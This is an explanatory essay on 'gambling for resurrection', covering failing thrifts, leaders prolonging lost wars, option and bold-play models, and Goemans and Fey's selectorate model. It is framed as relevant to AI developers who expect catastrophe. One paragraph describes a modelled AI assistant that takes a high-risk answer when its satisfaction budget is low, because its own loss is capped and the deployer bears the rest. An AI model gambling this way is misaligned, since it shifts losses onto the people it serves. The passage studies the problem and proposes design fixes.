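# Gambling for resurrection: why losing states, generals and failing banks take desperate risks, and what this predicts about AI developers

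## What gambling for resurrection is

Gambling for resurrection means taking a risky, often losing bet when one expects ruin if nothing changes. By 1990 economists were using the phrase for insolvent American savings institutions, and a few years later political scientists applied it to leaders who prolong wars they are losing.

Banks supplied the early examples. In *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*, the economist Edward Kane (1989) described several large savings and loan associations in Maryland (lenders, also called thrifts, that take deposits and make mostly home mortgages) that had lost their net worth to fraud. They attracted deposits with high interest rates and put the money into highly speculative land and construction loans. Similarly, if a war is going badly and peace now would mean losing office, a head of government may fight on in the hope of a late victory,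 even when a well-informed public would want to stop. A general's gamble is often a last offensive. In March 1918 Erich Ludendorff, who directed the German war effort in the west, attacked in France before American troops could arrive in strength, believing that a longer war would go against Germany.

An actor gambles for resurrection when, because it expects its default path to end in ruin, it chooses a high-variance option that is no better on average than the alternative and often worse. The default path is what the actor expects to happen if it does not gamble. Ruin is an outcome from which it cannot recover, such as insolvency, removal from office, total defeat or extinction. Ludendorff and the Maryland bankers resemble actors who gambled for resurrection, but whether they did is harder to establish than the resemblance suggests.

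Anyone who calls a decision gambling for resurrection has to show that the actor expected ruin on the default path, that the option it chose had higher variance than the others available, and that this option did not also have the best average result. People tend to forget the last requirement. A patient who will die within the month and accepts an operation that succeeds one time in ten is taking a long shot, but the operation is also the better choice on average, so no special theory is needed to explain the decision.

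### A worked example

Suppose a savings bank owes its depositors $100 million and has assets worth $96 million. Regulators will close it at the end of the year unless its assets cover the deposits, and a public insurer will repay depositors whatever the bank can't. The owners can buy government bonds, which are certain to bring the assets to $97 million, or lend to a property developer who has a one in four chance of succeeding. If he succeeds, the bank ends the year with $112 million. If he fails, it ends with $88 million.

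| In $ million | Bonds | Property loan |
|---|---|---|
| Assets at the end of the year | 97 for certain | 112 (one chance in four) or 88 (three in four) |
| Average assets | 97 | 94 |
| Chance that the bank stays open | none | one in four |
| What the owners keep, on average | 0 | 3 |
| What the insurer pays, on average | 3 | 9 |

The average weights each outcome by its probability, so the loan's average is a quarter of 112 plus three quarters of 88, or 94. Variance measures how widely the outcomes are spread around that average. It is the sum of their squared distances from the average, weighted by the same probabilities, which is 108 for the loan (a quarter of 18² plus three quarters of 6²) and zero for the bonds. The survival threshold is the outcome an actor must reach to stay solvent, in office or alive. Here it is $100 million, and ruin means closure. The bonds are better on average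 but always lead to ruin.

A person is risk seeking if he or she prefers a gamble to a sure outcome equal to the gamble's average. The bank's owners need not be risk seeking to prefer the loan to a sure $94 million in assets, or even a sure $97 million. Either sure amount would leave the owners themselves with nothing, while the loan would leave them with $3 million on average. They seem extremely risk seeking only if we look at the bank's assets alone.

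Now suppose the same bank starts with $130 million, and the bonds and the loan change its assets by the same amounts as before. After paying depositors, the owners would have $31 million with the bonds and an average of $28 million with the loan, so they buy the bonds. The only difference from the first case is how far the bank is from the threshold.

The example also shows that "no better on average" is ambiguous. The loan leaves the owners with more on average, but it is $3 million worse for the bank's assets, which determine how much everyone together ends up with. The definition has to use everyone's combined outcome, because if we counted only the actor's own payoff, we would leave out other people's losses and many gambles for resurrection would count as ordinary good bets.

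Real thresholds are less clear-cut than this one, partly because someone has to decide where they are. The Council of Economic Advisers (1986) reported in *The Federal Role in Credit Markets* that 461 thrifts had negative net worth in June 1985 under generally accepted accounting principles, but only 88 did under the looser rules that thrift regulators had adopted. A thrift that was insolvent in an economist's sense could therefore stay open and gamble for years.

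Doing nothing can also be a gamble. Thrifts had traditionally made fixed-rate loans lasting decades and funded them with short-term deposits, so an insolvent thrift that simply kept its old mortgages was betting that interest rates would fall. Rates did fall after 1981, and *The Federal Role in Credit Markets* estimated that the industry's net worth, adjusted for interest rates but not for bad loans, was positive again by June 1985. Whether a decision was a gamble for resurrection depends on what the actor believed when it chose and what else it could have done, so a good or bad outcome tells us little about whether it was one.

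### Where the phrase comes from

Economists understood the incentive well before the phrase became common. *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (Romer and Weingast, 1991) cites warnings from 1931 and 1936 that deposit insurance would encourage banks to take risks. The problem became severe around 1980, when a surge in interest rates wiped out the thrifts' net worth at market prices and regulators allowed many insolvent ones to keep operating. Kane called these "zombie" institutions in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance* (1987), and two years later he described the same idea as "endgame gambles by failing clients".

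Romer and Weingast wrote their paper for a conference in May 1990. They put "gambling for resurrection" in quotation marks, as a term already in use, and credited nobody with inventing it. They argued that if a zombie thrift's investments failed, its owners had little or nothing to lose, because the additional losses fell on the federal insurer and ultimately on taxpayers. If the investments paid off, the thrift might become solvent again and its owners would keep the gains. When they wrote, official estimates put the cost to taxpayers above $300 billion.

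Romer and Weingast were most interested in why anyone let this go on. They argued that Congress shielded failing thrifts from regulators who wanted to close them, and kept the insurer too short of money to close them all. A desperate actor therefore also needs an opportunity to gamble, and people with the power to stop the gamble may have their own reasons not to. Kane went further and described the officials as gamblers too. An official who expects to move to a better job soon has a strong incentive to delay admitting a loss, because a successor will then have to explain it.

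*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) brought the phrase into the study of war. Citizens often know much less than their leader about whether a foreign war is worth fighting, so they have to judge the leader by how the war turns out. The threat of dismissal deters leaders from reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to continue. A disappointing peace would end that leader's career, even though the country could live with it and might be much better off. The first thing to establish in such a case is therefore who faces ruin without the gamble.

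Banking researchers have since adopted the phrase. *Gambling for Resurrection in Iceland*, by Baldursson and Portes, describes a banking sector whose three major banks collapsed on three successive days in October 2008. But *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) found that the average distressed American bank reduced its debts and its risk, so the phrase's popularity isn't evidence that the behaviour is common.

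### Competing explanations

Even when an actor meets all three requirements, its choice has at least three possible explanations. The bank in the worked example fits every one, so we can rarely tell from a single bank failure which is right.

One explanation is that limited liability caps what the actor can lose and leaves any further losses to someone else. Kane observed that once a firm is insolvent, the downside of carrying on falls mostly on its creditors or whoever has guaranteed its debts. If the owners in the example had to cover any shortfall themselves, they would choose the bonds, which would cost them $3 million, over the loan, which would cost them an average of $6 million. If this explanation is right, actors should gamble less as their own stake grows. *The Federal Role in Credit Markets* made the same point about well-capitalised banks, whose owners have a lot to lose before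 the insurer steps in.

Another explanation is that only outcomes above a threshold count. This explanation applies even if nobody else bears the losses. A president whom voters will remove after even a narrow defeat in war would lose no more office in a rout, and so may prefer a small chance of victory to a certain but modest failure. Owners who were personally liable for every dollar but cared only about keeping the bank open would still make the property loan, because one chance in four is better than none. They would reject the loan if a safe option reached the threshold. For example, if the bonds brought the assets to $101 million, the loan would only put the bank in danger.

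The remaining, psychological explanation is that people value losses differently from gains. According to prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options, they judge outcomes from a reference point and often become risk seeking when every option looks like a loss. Suppose a bank's assets have fallen from $140 million to $130 million in the past year, but it is in no danger of closing and its owners would bear any likely loss themselves. If they still take a poor bet in the hope of getting back to $140 million, a reference point at last year's figure can explain their choice, but the cap and the threshold cannot.

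These explanations can apply together, and in a failing bank or a losing war they probably often do. It still matters which ones apply, because the remedies differ. For example, making owners liable for losses would not restrain a leader who cares only about staying in office.

A rival explanation is that the actor misjudged the odds and was not gambling for resurrection. If the owners in the example had believed that the developer would succeed one time in two, they would have expected an average result of $100 million from the loan, better than the bonds, and thought it a sound investment. In *Disaster myopia in international banking*, Guttentag and Herring (1986) use "disaster myopia" to describe one form of this mistake, the tendency to underrate rare and severe shocks. The thrifts' original trouble looks more like error than desperation, because they took on enormous interest-rate risk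 while they were solvent and rates were low and stable, before they had any reason to expect ruin.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell a desperate bet from a mistaken one, because the same loan appears in the books either way. Records of what people believed at the time help most. Kane used sworn depositions and legislative hearings to show that managers of the deposit-insurance funds in Ohio and Maryland knew, well before the funds failed in 1985, that important client thrifts were insolvent and taking improper risks. The case of members of Congress is less clear. Romer and Weingast thought that most of them expected the thrift problem to subside as it had a few years earlier, an expectation that the lenient accounting rules encouraged. Comparison with similar actors who were in no danger also helps. If healthy banks made the same loans on the same information, a shared mistake becomes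 a more plausible explanation than desperation among the weak banks.

Fraud further complicates the savings and loan cases. Akerlof and Romer's *Looting* describes bankruptcy for profit, in which owners enrich themselves at the expense of a firm they expect to fail. Such owners are not hoping for a resurrection. The Maryland thrifts therefore call for caution, because self-enrichment and speculative lending went on in the same institutions.

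Gambling for resurrection may be relevant to AI developers because some of the people building the most capable systems state a substantial p(doom), their personal probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and expect rivals to go ahead whether or not they do. If they believe the default outcome is ruin, they may be willing to take drastic long shots to avoid it, and everyone else would also bear the losses if a long shot failed.

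## Formal models of banks and gamblers near ruin

Economists usually model a failing bank with the theory of options, because limited liability gives its owners the same pattern of gains and losses as the holder of an option. A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price by a fixed date. Its holder profits if the thing turns out to be worth more than that price and otherwise lets the option lapse. Similarly, if an indebted company's assets are worth more than its debts, the shareholders can pay the debts and keep the difference, and otherwise they can leave the assets to the creditors.

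Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020), in *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*, trace the argument to papers from the 1970s. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the price of an option in 1973. An option becomes more valuable as the underlying asset becomes more volatile, because its holder collects the larger gains and escapes the larger losses. Robert Merton extended the approach to company shares in 1974. Shareholders of an indebted firm can therefore profit by making it riskier, even if its assets gain nothing on average, and the creditors lose what the shareholders gain. Michael Jensen and William Meckling modelled this incentive in 1976.

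When a government insures a bank's deposits, it takes on the depositors' share of the loss if the bank fails. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, treated the guarantee as a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price. A failing bank in effect sells its assets to the insurer for the full amount it owes depositors, however little the assets are worth.

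Let A be the value of the bank's assets at the end of the year and D its deposits. Under the two options, the owners receive A − D if that is positive, and the insurer pays D − A if that is positive; otherwise each amount is zero. The owners' receipts minus the insurer's payment therefore always equal A − D. Since D is fixed, any gain to the owners that doesn't come from a higher average A must come from the insurer.

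For example, suppose a bank has assets of 95 and owes depositors 100 in a year, with no interest. If the assets have a volatility of 5 per cent a year, the Black–Scholes formula values the owners' call at about 0.4 and the insurer's obligation at about 5.4. At 20 per cent, the figures rise to about 5.5 and 10.5. The average value of the assets is the same in both cases, so the extra risk only transfers about 5 from the insurer to the owners.

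### A weak bank and a stronger one

Like the owners of the savings bank described earlier, they may accept a lower average return to get the extra risk. Suppose the bank with assets of 95 can take a gamble that raises its assets by 35 with probability 0.2 and otherwise lowers them by 15. A stronger bank, with assets of 110 and the same deposits, can take the same gamble. If either bank declines, its assets stay the same.

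| | Weak bank declines | Weak bank gambles | Stronger bank declines | Stronger bank gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets at the end of the year | 95 | 130 or 80 | 110 | 145 or 95 |
| Average assets | 95 | 90 | 110 | 105 |
| What the owners keep, on average | 0 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| What the insurer pays, on average | 5 | 16 | 0 | 4 |

The gamble destroys 5 of value on average at each bank. At the weak bank it also raises the insurer's expected loss by 11, from 5 to 16, so the owners gain 6, the difference between the 11 shifted to the insurer and the 5 destroyed. At the stronger bank the insurer's expected loss rises by only 4, so the owners would lose 1 and they refuse the gamble.

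The owners stop preferring the gamble once assets reach 108.75, so limited liability can tempt a solvent bank too. With assets of 105, the owners would gamble because they would have 8 on average instead of 5 for certain. Even the bank with 110 would accept a gamble with a wide enough spread of outcomes. If it could put everything into a venture that paid 525 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, its average assets would again fall to 105, but its owners would have 85 on average instead of 10.

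At the weak bank, by contrast, small gambles are useless to the owners, because a bet that moved its assets to 98 or 92 would leave them with nothing either way. They also have little reason to rescue the bank with their own money. If they put in 10, its assets would rise to 105 but their equity would rise only to 5, because the other 5 would cover the insurer's loss. This reluctance can lead shareholders of a heavily indebted firm to turn down even profitable projects that they would have to fund with new equity. Ben-David and colleagues credit Stewart Myers (1977) with starting the literature on it.

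### What weakens the incentive

The example leaves out several things that restrain real owners and managers, including charter value, the future profits a bank forfeits if it fails. Suppose the bank with assets of 105 has a charter value of 10, which its owners keep only if the bank survives the year. Declining the gamble then gives them 15, while accepting it gives them a one-in-five chance of 50, or 10 on average. They decline, although they would have gambled without the charter value. A bank that earns high profits because it faces little competition has more to lose, so models of this kind predict it will take less risk.

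Charter value makes gambling more attractive to a bank that would otherwise be sure to close. The owners of the bank with assets of 95 get nothing if they decline the gamble, whatever the charter is worth. If the charter is worth 10, a successful gamble gives them 40 instead of 30. The gamble succeeds one time in five, so its average payoff rises from 6 to 8. Future profits therefore discourage gambling only if the bank has a reasonable chance of surviving without it. Banks in distress also tend to have poorer prospects, and so less charter value to lose.

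Managers' career concerns affect risk-taking in much the same way. A chief executive usually loses the job when a firm fails, along with the value of skills and knowledge that are useful only there. Managers may also have much of their wealth tied up in the firm, whereas outside shareholders can spread theirs over many companies. Both facts make managers more cautious than their shareholders would like. But Ben-David and colleagues also note that managers without any profitable project may choose a risky one because it gives them some chance of staying. In the example, the manager of the stronger bank is certain to keep the job by declining the gamble and has only a one-in-five chance by accepting it. The manager of the weak bank does best by accepting, which gives a one-in-five chance of keeping the job.

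Supervisors can forbid the gamble or close the bank before the gamble becomes attractive. Owners start to prefer this particular gamble when they still have 8.75 of their own money in the bank, so a supervisor who waits until the assets no longer cover the deposits will be too late. In 1991 Congress passed the FDIC Improvement Act, which required American regulators to intervene in stages as a bank's capital fell, partly because legislators believed that thrifts had gambled for resurrection in the 1980s. A capital rule alone can't remove the incentive, since even the bank with 110 would accept the venture that paid 525 or nothing. Supervisors also have to limit what a bank can invest in.

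Creditors who watch the bank can do some of this work themselves. Without deposit insurance, the weak bank's depositors would expect to get back 95 if it declined the gamble and only 84 if it accepted. They would have good reason to withdraw their money or demand more interest once they suspected a gamble. Lenders to ordinary companies write covenants that restrict what the borrower may do, and they can make short-term loans so that they have frequent chances to stop lending. Shareholders benefit from such restraints when the company first borrows, because lenders who fear a later gamble charge higher interest from the start. But shareholders can't credibly promise never to exploit their creditors, and insured depositors have no reason to ask for such a promise.

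Because these restraints all work against the option incentive, we can't tell from theory alone whether the average distressed bank will take more risk or less.

### Bold play

A person may also take bad bets when nobody else will cover the losses. In *How to Gamble If You Must*, Dubins, Savage and Sudderth imagine a gambler at a casino who has $1,000 and needs $10,000 by morning. Anything less is worth nothing to her. Every bet favours the house, so no system of betting can raise her average wealth above $1,000. If she plays until she has either $10,000 or nothing, her chance of success must be less than one in ten, and how much less depends on how she bets.

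A gambler who is trying to reach a target sum, and can only bet repeatedly at the same unfavourable odds, can't do better than what Dubins and Savage call bold play. On each bet she stakes everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

Suppose she has 20, needs 100, and wins each even-money bet with probability 0.45. She first stakes all 20. If she wins, she stakes all 40, and if she wins again, she has 80 and stakes only the 20 she still needs. If she loses that bet, she has 60 and stakes 40, and if she loses again, she is back to 20. Siegrist's article, also called *How to Gamble If You Must*, gives the equations for her chance of success, and the table compares bold play with betting the same amount every time.

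| Stake on each bet | Chance of turning 20 into 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 9.5 million |
| 5 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 7.7% |
| 20 | 12.9% |
| Bold play | 15.0% |

Small stakes do badly because they expose more money to the house's advantage. On average, the gambler loses a tenth of what she stakes. If she stakes 1 at a time, she will make about 200 bets before she finishes, so she can expect to lose essentially all of her 20. With bold play, she makes fewer than two bets on average and stakes only about 50 in total, so she can expect to lose about 5.

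High variance relative to her average loss helps the gambler. Large stakes are one way to get it, but she could do better still if the casino offered longer odds. Dubins and colleagues report that, if she may choose any bet on which she loses at least a tenth of her stake on average, her chance of turning 20 into 100 can come close to 18 per cent. To achieve this, she repeatedly places very small stakes on very unlikely events, each of which would take her straight to the target. Even with even-money bets, bold play isn't the only best strategy. Siegrist shows that she could aim first for 50, staking no more than she needs to get there, and then bet the 50, with exactly the same chance of success. Her first bet would still be all 20, but if she won it she would next stake only 10 of her 40, and an observer who saw only that second bet might not realise how desperate she was.

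This gambler becomes cautious once the odds favour her. If she wins each bet with probability 0.55 instead of 0.45, staking 1 at a time takes her from 20 to 100 about 98 per cent of the time, while bold play succeeds only about 26 per cent of the time. Small bets let her advantage accumulate, whereas bold play risks everything on the first bet. At exactly even odds, both methods succeed 20 per cent of the time.

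The model assumes that she knows the odds, can't earn the money any other way and gains nothing by falling just short. Few real thresholds are that sharp. If 90 were nearly as good as 100, she would often do better to stop at 90.

### Optimising agents near ruin

In other models, agents care about every gain and loss, not just whether they reach the target, and they maximise their average payoff. Some of these agents still gamble near ruin.

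*Last Resort Gambles, Risky Debt and Liquidation Policy* (Agliardi and Andergassen, 2006) models a manager who owns a firm whose profits rise and fall with demand. The manager can close the firm for good and collect a fixed sum for its assets. While the firm is open, the manager can take on a project that adds the same amount to current profits whatever the level of demand, but may bankrupt the firm. The possible loss is the difference between the firm's value as a going concern and the sum its assets would fetch, and this difference shrinks as demand falls. The manager therefore runs the firm normally when demand is strong, gambles when it is weak, and closes the firm when it is weaker still.

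In this model the manager gambles even if the firm has no debt, and heavy debt makes the manager less willing to gamble. Interest payments reduce the owner's share of the firm's cash flow, so the owner gains less by keeping the firm alive. Above a certain level of debt, the gamble is never worthwhile. In the option models, debt makes gambling more attractive because the gambles offer a chance of a very large success, most of which goes to the owners. Agliardi and Andergassen's project only brings in a little more money while the firm waits for demand to recover. Whether debt encourages gambling depends partly on which gambles are available. When the firm has no debt, the project also raises the firm's total value, so it is closer to the dying patient's operation than to gambling for resurrection.

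Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studied a more general case. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which an agent makes repeated choices and the result of each depends only on that choice and the agent's current state. Bellman optimality means that each choice is the best one, assuming the agent also chooses optimally later. Chen's agent is some distance from a catastrophic state that it can never leave once it enters. At each step it can take a safe action that moves it by a known amount, or a risky one that moves it further in one direction or the other. Its reward is the distance it gains or loses. The agent is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average reward, and it gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones.

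When both actions bring the agent closer to catastrophe on average, it gambles once catastrophe is near. In one of Chen's examples, the safe action always moves the agent 16 units closer, while the risky action moves it 30 units away with probability 0.4 and 50 units closer otherwise, an average of 18 units closer. An agent 10 units from catastrophe will reach it at once if it plays safe. If it gambles, it has a 40 per cent chance of moving to 40 units away, where it can play safe twice before it faces the same choice again. Catastrophe will come eventually whatever the agent does, but the gamble can delay it. Because catastrophe carries a penalty of 100,000 and the agent discounts the future by 5 per cent a step, even a short delay is worth far more than the 2 extra units the gamble loses on average.

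The same agent becomes cautious when its prospects are good. In another of Chen's examples, the safe action gains 1 unit for certain, while the risky action gains 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise loses 30, for an average gain of 5.1. Within 30 units of catastrophe, where a single loss could be fatal, the agent always takes the safe action. It accepts slow progress because it can take the better bets once it is out of danger.

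Predicting whether the agent will gamble therefore requires knowing both how close it is to ruin and where the safe action leads. Chen solved the model for 495 combinations of settings. In all 69 where both actions led downwards, the agent gambled in the positions nearest catastrophe, but it usually played safe further away. In the example above, it gambled only within 16 units of catastrophe, the range in which the safe action would have meant immediate ruin. An actor in decline may look prudent until it is close to ruin.

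Chen also trained a simple learning program without giving it the rules, and it learned the same pattern by trial and error. The results held when random noise affected the size of each move. But the model has only two actions, one kind of danger and one measure of how well the agent is doing, and Chen doesn't claim that it explains human behaviour. Still, in the favourable setting the agent's prospects fall more after a loss than they rise after an equal gain, which resembles the loss aversion of prospect theory even though the agent has no psychology. If a person near ruin behaves like this, we can't infer from the behaviour alone that feelings about losses are responsible.

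The gamble in Chen's declining case is worse on average only over the next step. Once the agent counts the value of delay, gambling is its best choice on average. The gamble would be gambling for resurrection, as defined here, only if other people bore losses that the agent left out of its calculation.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) adds those omitted costs to the model. Its agent maximises total reward over a fixed number of rounds, with a budget that grows or shrinks with each reward, and must stop for good if the budget reaches zero. The agent can't lose more than its budget, so whoever deployed it bears any further loss. This cap on losses encourages it to take risks, while the prospect of rewards in later rounds gives it a reason to avoid ruin, much as charter value does for a bank.

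The paper's running example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always adds 1. A moderate answer adds 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise subtracts 20, for an average of 7. An extremely detailed answer adds 10 with probability 0.95 and otherwise subtracts 100, for an average of 4.5. If satisfaction stands at 10 with one round left, the assistant can't lose more than 10. The averages for the assistant are then 1, 8 and 9, so it gives the extremely detailed answer. With one round left, the moderate answer is the better choice for the assistant only if satisfaction is above 50.

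If satisfaction is low but many rounds remain, the assistant turns cautious. It asks for more detail and builds up satisfaction slowly, because ending the conversation would forfeit later rewards. In the policies Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, the assistant stopped giving the risky answer only when the number of rounds rose from 100 to 200. With a large enough budget, neither consideration matters and it gives the moderate answer, which has the best average. Unlike Chen's gambling agent, this one isn't in decline, since all three actions have positive averages. It gambles because few rounds remain and it has little to lose.

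Harsher penalties don't change this. If the penalty for the worst outcome were 1,000 instead of 100, an assistant with a budget of 10 would still lose only 10 and would make the same choice. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to make a safe alternative more attractive instead. In the final round of the example, that means raising the reward for asking for more detail from 1 to more than 9. This works only if the agent has an action that can't lead to the bad outcome. Their model also assumes that the agent knows all the probabilities and calculates perfectly.

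## Formal models of leaders and generals who expect to lose

A debt sets a bank's survival threshold, and a target sum sets a gambler's. A political leader's threshold depends on what other people will accept, so models of wartime leaders also have to explain why those people punish failure and whether they could choose not to.

### Judging leaders by results

In Downs and Rocke's model, citizens know less than their leader about the case for a war, so they decide whether to keep the leader based on how the war turns out.

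A simplified example with invented numbers shows what this rule does. Suppose the country would gain 10 from a war that went well and lose 10 from one that went badly, so citizens would want to fight only if the chance of failure was below 50 per cent. Only the leader knows that chance. The leader values the prestige of going to war half as much as staying in office. If citizens never removed anyone, this leader would start every available war. If they removed every leader whose war failed, the leader would fight only when the chance of failure was below 50 per cent, as the citizens want.

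The rule has drawbacks even when it works. A leader who fights with an 80 per cent chance of success has made the right decision, but will still lose office one time in five. A leader who takes no pleasure in war and cares only about office won't fight even with a 90 per cent chance of success. Downs and Rocke wanted to deter overly passive leaders as well as overly aggressive ones, but in this example the threat that restrains an aggressive leader also stops a passive one from fighting when that is the right decision.

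The side effect appears when a war is going badly. Suppose the leader can now make peace and accept the loss of 10, or fight on with a 10 per cent chance of still gaining 10 and a 90 per cent chance of losing 30. The country loses 26 on average if the war continues. But the leader is certain to be removed after making peace and has a one in ten chance of staying in office by fighting on, so the leader fights on. Widening the war could also keep the leader in office if it offered some chance of victory that the present campaign did not.

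The prospect of another chance also weakens the original deterrent. A leader who can expect to survive one failing war in ten will start a war with as little as a 45 per cent chance of success. Citizens who foresaw the later gamble would want that chance to be above 72 per cent, because the gamble raises their average loss from a failing war from 10 to 26. But if citizens never removed a leader for making peace early, an aggressive leader could start any war and stay in office by abandoning it at the first setback.

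### A leader who cares only about office

In Downs and Rocke's model, leaders gamble because citizens lack relevant information. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) presents a model in which everyone has all the relevant information and leaders still gamble.

In the model, the outcome of a dispute between two countries is a number from 0 to 1. Each leader cares only about staying in office, which requires support from more than half of the selectorate, the people whose backing a leader needs. The probability that each member supports the leader rises linearly as the outcome improves.

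Suppose the selectorate has 101 members, and each supports the leader with a probability equal to the outcome. The leader then has the following chance of winning a majority.

| Outcome of the war | Leader's chance of staying in office |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | almost none |
| 0.40 | 2% |
| 0.45 | 16% |
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 84% |
| 0.60 | 98% |
| 0.70 | almost certain |

As each member's support rises, the chance of a majority follows an S-shaped curve, barely moving at first, climbing steeply around 0.5 and then levelling off. In the lower half of the curve, an improvement helps the leader more than an equal setback hurts. A leader who expects support of 0.45 has a 16 per cent chance of staying, and an even bet between 0.40 and 0.50 would raise it to 26 per cent. In the upper half, the reverse is true. A leader who expects 0.55 has an 84 per cent chance, and an even bet between 0.50 and 0.60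 would lower it to 74 per cent.

Both leaders want the best chance of keeping office, and the rule for keeping it leads one to seek risk and the other to avoid it, even though neither likes risk for its own sake. Prospect theory also predicts risk seeking when things are going badly, but Goemans and Fey point out that students of international relations have struggled to specify a leader's reference point in advance. A threshold set by political institutions should be easier to identify before the leader acts, at least where the rules for removing leaders are clear.

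### The best available gamble

Goemans and Fey let a leader choose any gamble whose average equals the outcome the leader would otherwise expect. To see which gamble is best, suppose the leader expects an outcome of 0.3 and the threshold is sharp, so the leader is certain to keep office with 0.5 or more and to lose it with anything less. All the gambles in the table therefore average 0.3.

| Possible outcomes | Chance of the better outcome | Leader's chance of staying in office |
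|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for certain | – | 0% |
| 0.2 or 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 or 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 or 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 or 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 0 or 1 | 30% | 30% |

The leader does best by risking complete defeat for an outcome just good enough to survive. Aiming for total victory would halve the chance of survival and bring no extra benefit, just as a bold gambler stakes no more than she needs to reach her target. No other gamble can beat 60 per cent. The outcome can't fall below 0, so if it reached 0.5 more than 60 per cent of the time, its average would exceed 0.3.

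The general method is to find the smallest concave curve that lies on or above the leader's S-shaped one. A curve is concave if a straight line between any two of its points never rises above it, and a leader whose chances followed such a curve could never gain from a gamble. The concave curve has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top of the S, from one end of the scale to the other. Where the string touches the S, the leader should accept the expected outcome. Where it lifts off, it runs straight between two points on the S, and the best gamble is between the outcomes at those points. The string's height at the expected outcome is the leader's best chance of staying in office. With the sharp threshold, the string rises straight from zero at an outcome of 0 to 100 per cent at 0.5, so at 0.3 its height is 60 per cent.

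With the selectorate of 101, an outcome of 0.5 gives the leader only an even chance of a majority, so a gamble between 0 and 0.5 would save the leader 30 per cent of the time. The string touches the curve of the leader's chances at about 0.59, so the best gamble is between 0 and 0.59, which saves the leader about 49 per cent of the time. Uncertainty about the threshold makes the leader aim higher and succeed less often.

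The model leaves out the costs of war, and all its gambles have the same average outcome as the default path. Goemans and Fey argue that leaders would still gamble if war were costly, because they strictly prefer the gamble. In the sharp-threshold example, the leader would accept a gamble with a one-in-five chance of 0.5 and a four-in-five chance of 0. Its average of 0.1 is far worse for the country than a certain 0.3, but with 0.3 the leader is sure to lose office.

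### When the stronger side pays for peace

An opponent who expects a gamble may prefer to prevent it by offering a settlement. In Goemans and Fey's game, one leader moves first and either offers a settlement or gambles. The other can accept an offer, or reject it and gamble. If the first leader gambles, the other can add risk but can't remove any.

Suppose only the stronger side can make an offer. Goemans and Fey prove that, with large enough selectorates, it offers enough to prevent the gamble if the outcome matters more to its own selectorate than to the weaker side's. If the outcome matters more to the weaker side's selectorate, the stronger side lets the weaker leader gamble. When only the weaker side can make an offer, its leader always gambles, because the stronger leader is already fairly safe and won't accept less than the expected outcome.

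The war "matters more" to a selectorate if its leader needs a larger share of the disputed goods for a given level of support. The stronger leader in the model needs half the goods for an even chance of staying in office. The two leaders can divide the goods so that both will probably stay in office if the weaker leader needs less than half for the same chance, but not if the weaker leader needs more than half.

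Goemans and Fey's formulas give the following results for selectorates of 200 when the stronger side expects a share of 0.8 and the weaker side 0.2.

| | Weaker leader is easier to satisfy | Weaker leader is harder to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Share that gives the weaker leader an even chance of office | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Smallest share the weaker leader accepts instead of gambling | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Stronger leader's chance of office after a settlement | 93% | 18% |
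| Stronger leader's chance of office if the weaker leader gambles | 78% | 74% |

The settlement gives the weaker side 0.40, twice what it could expect from the war. Even when the stronger leader prefers this settlement, the stronger country gives up 0.20 on average to improve its leader's chances of survival. Goemans and Fey believe their results would hold if leaders also cared about the outcome. But a stronger leader who cared a lot about it would be reluctant to concede this much, so real opponents may let desperate leaders gamble more often than the theorem suggests.

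### Small defeats and large ones

In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans argued that leaders' behavior in war depends on whether they expect defeat to bring exile, prison or death as well as loss of office, and on how badly they would have to lose to suffer these punishments.

He distinguished three kinds of regime. A democratic leader who suffers a modest defeat will probably lose office but can expect a safe retirement. A dictator who represses all opposition can usually survive a modest defeat and needs to fear only a disastrous one. Leaders of regimes in between, which exclude much of the population from power but can't fully repress it, face severe punishment after either kind of defeat. His main example of these in-between regimes was Imperial Germany.

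The sharp-threshold example can show why this matters. Suppose office is worth 1 to the leader, safe retirement 0 and severe punishment −2, and total defeat always brings severe punishment. The leader can settle for 0.3 or take a gamble that yields 0.5 with a 60 per cent chance and 0 otherwise.

| | Value of settling | Value of gambling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic leader | 0 | −0.2 | settle |
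| Repressive dictator | 1 | −0.2 | settle |
| Leader of a regime in between | −2 | −0.2 | gamble |

The gamble has the same value to each leader, but they choose differently because a modest defeat has different consequences for them. Harsh punishment discourages gambling if leaders face it only after a disaster, but encourages gambling if they face it after any defeat, because a larger defeat then can't leave them worse off, as with limited liability in banking.

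The democratic leader's caution depends on that extra punishment for total defeat. If every defeated democratic leader could retire safely, gambling would be worth 0.6 to this leader and settling nothing. Goemans and Fey's model leaves out differences in what happens to leaders after removal, so it gives an elected leader the same reason to gamble as any other leader who needs a majority. They suggest adding these differences in later work. Without them, the model and Goemans's earlier theory make different predictions about democracies.

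Goemans also used the theory to explain why some governments demand more as their prospects worsen, when one would normally expect them to demand less. The leader of an in-between regime needs terms good enough to compensate the population for its sacrifices, which grow as the war continues. In the example, this might raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. The best gamble would then succeed only half the time, but it would still be worth −0.5 to the leader, compared with −2 for settling. According to Goemans and Fey, German leaders in December 1916 were pessimistic about the war but increased their demands, mainly to reward the German people.

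### When generals share the incentive

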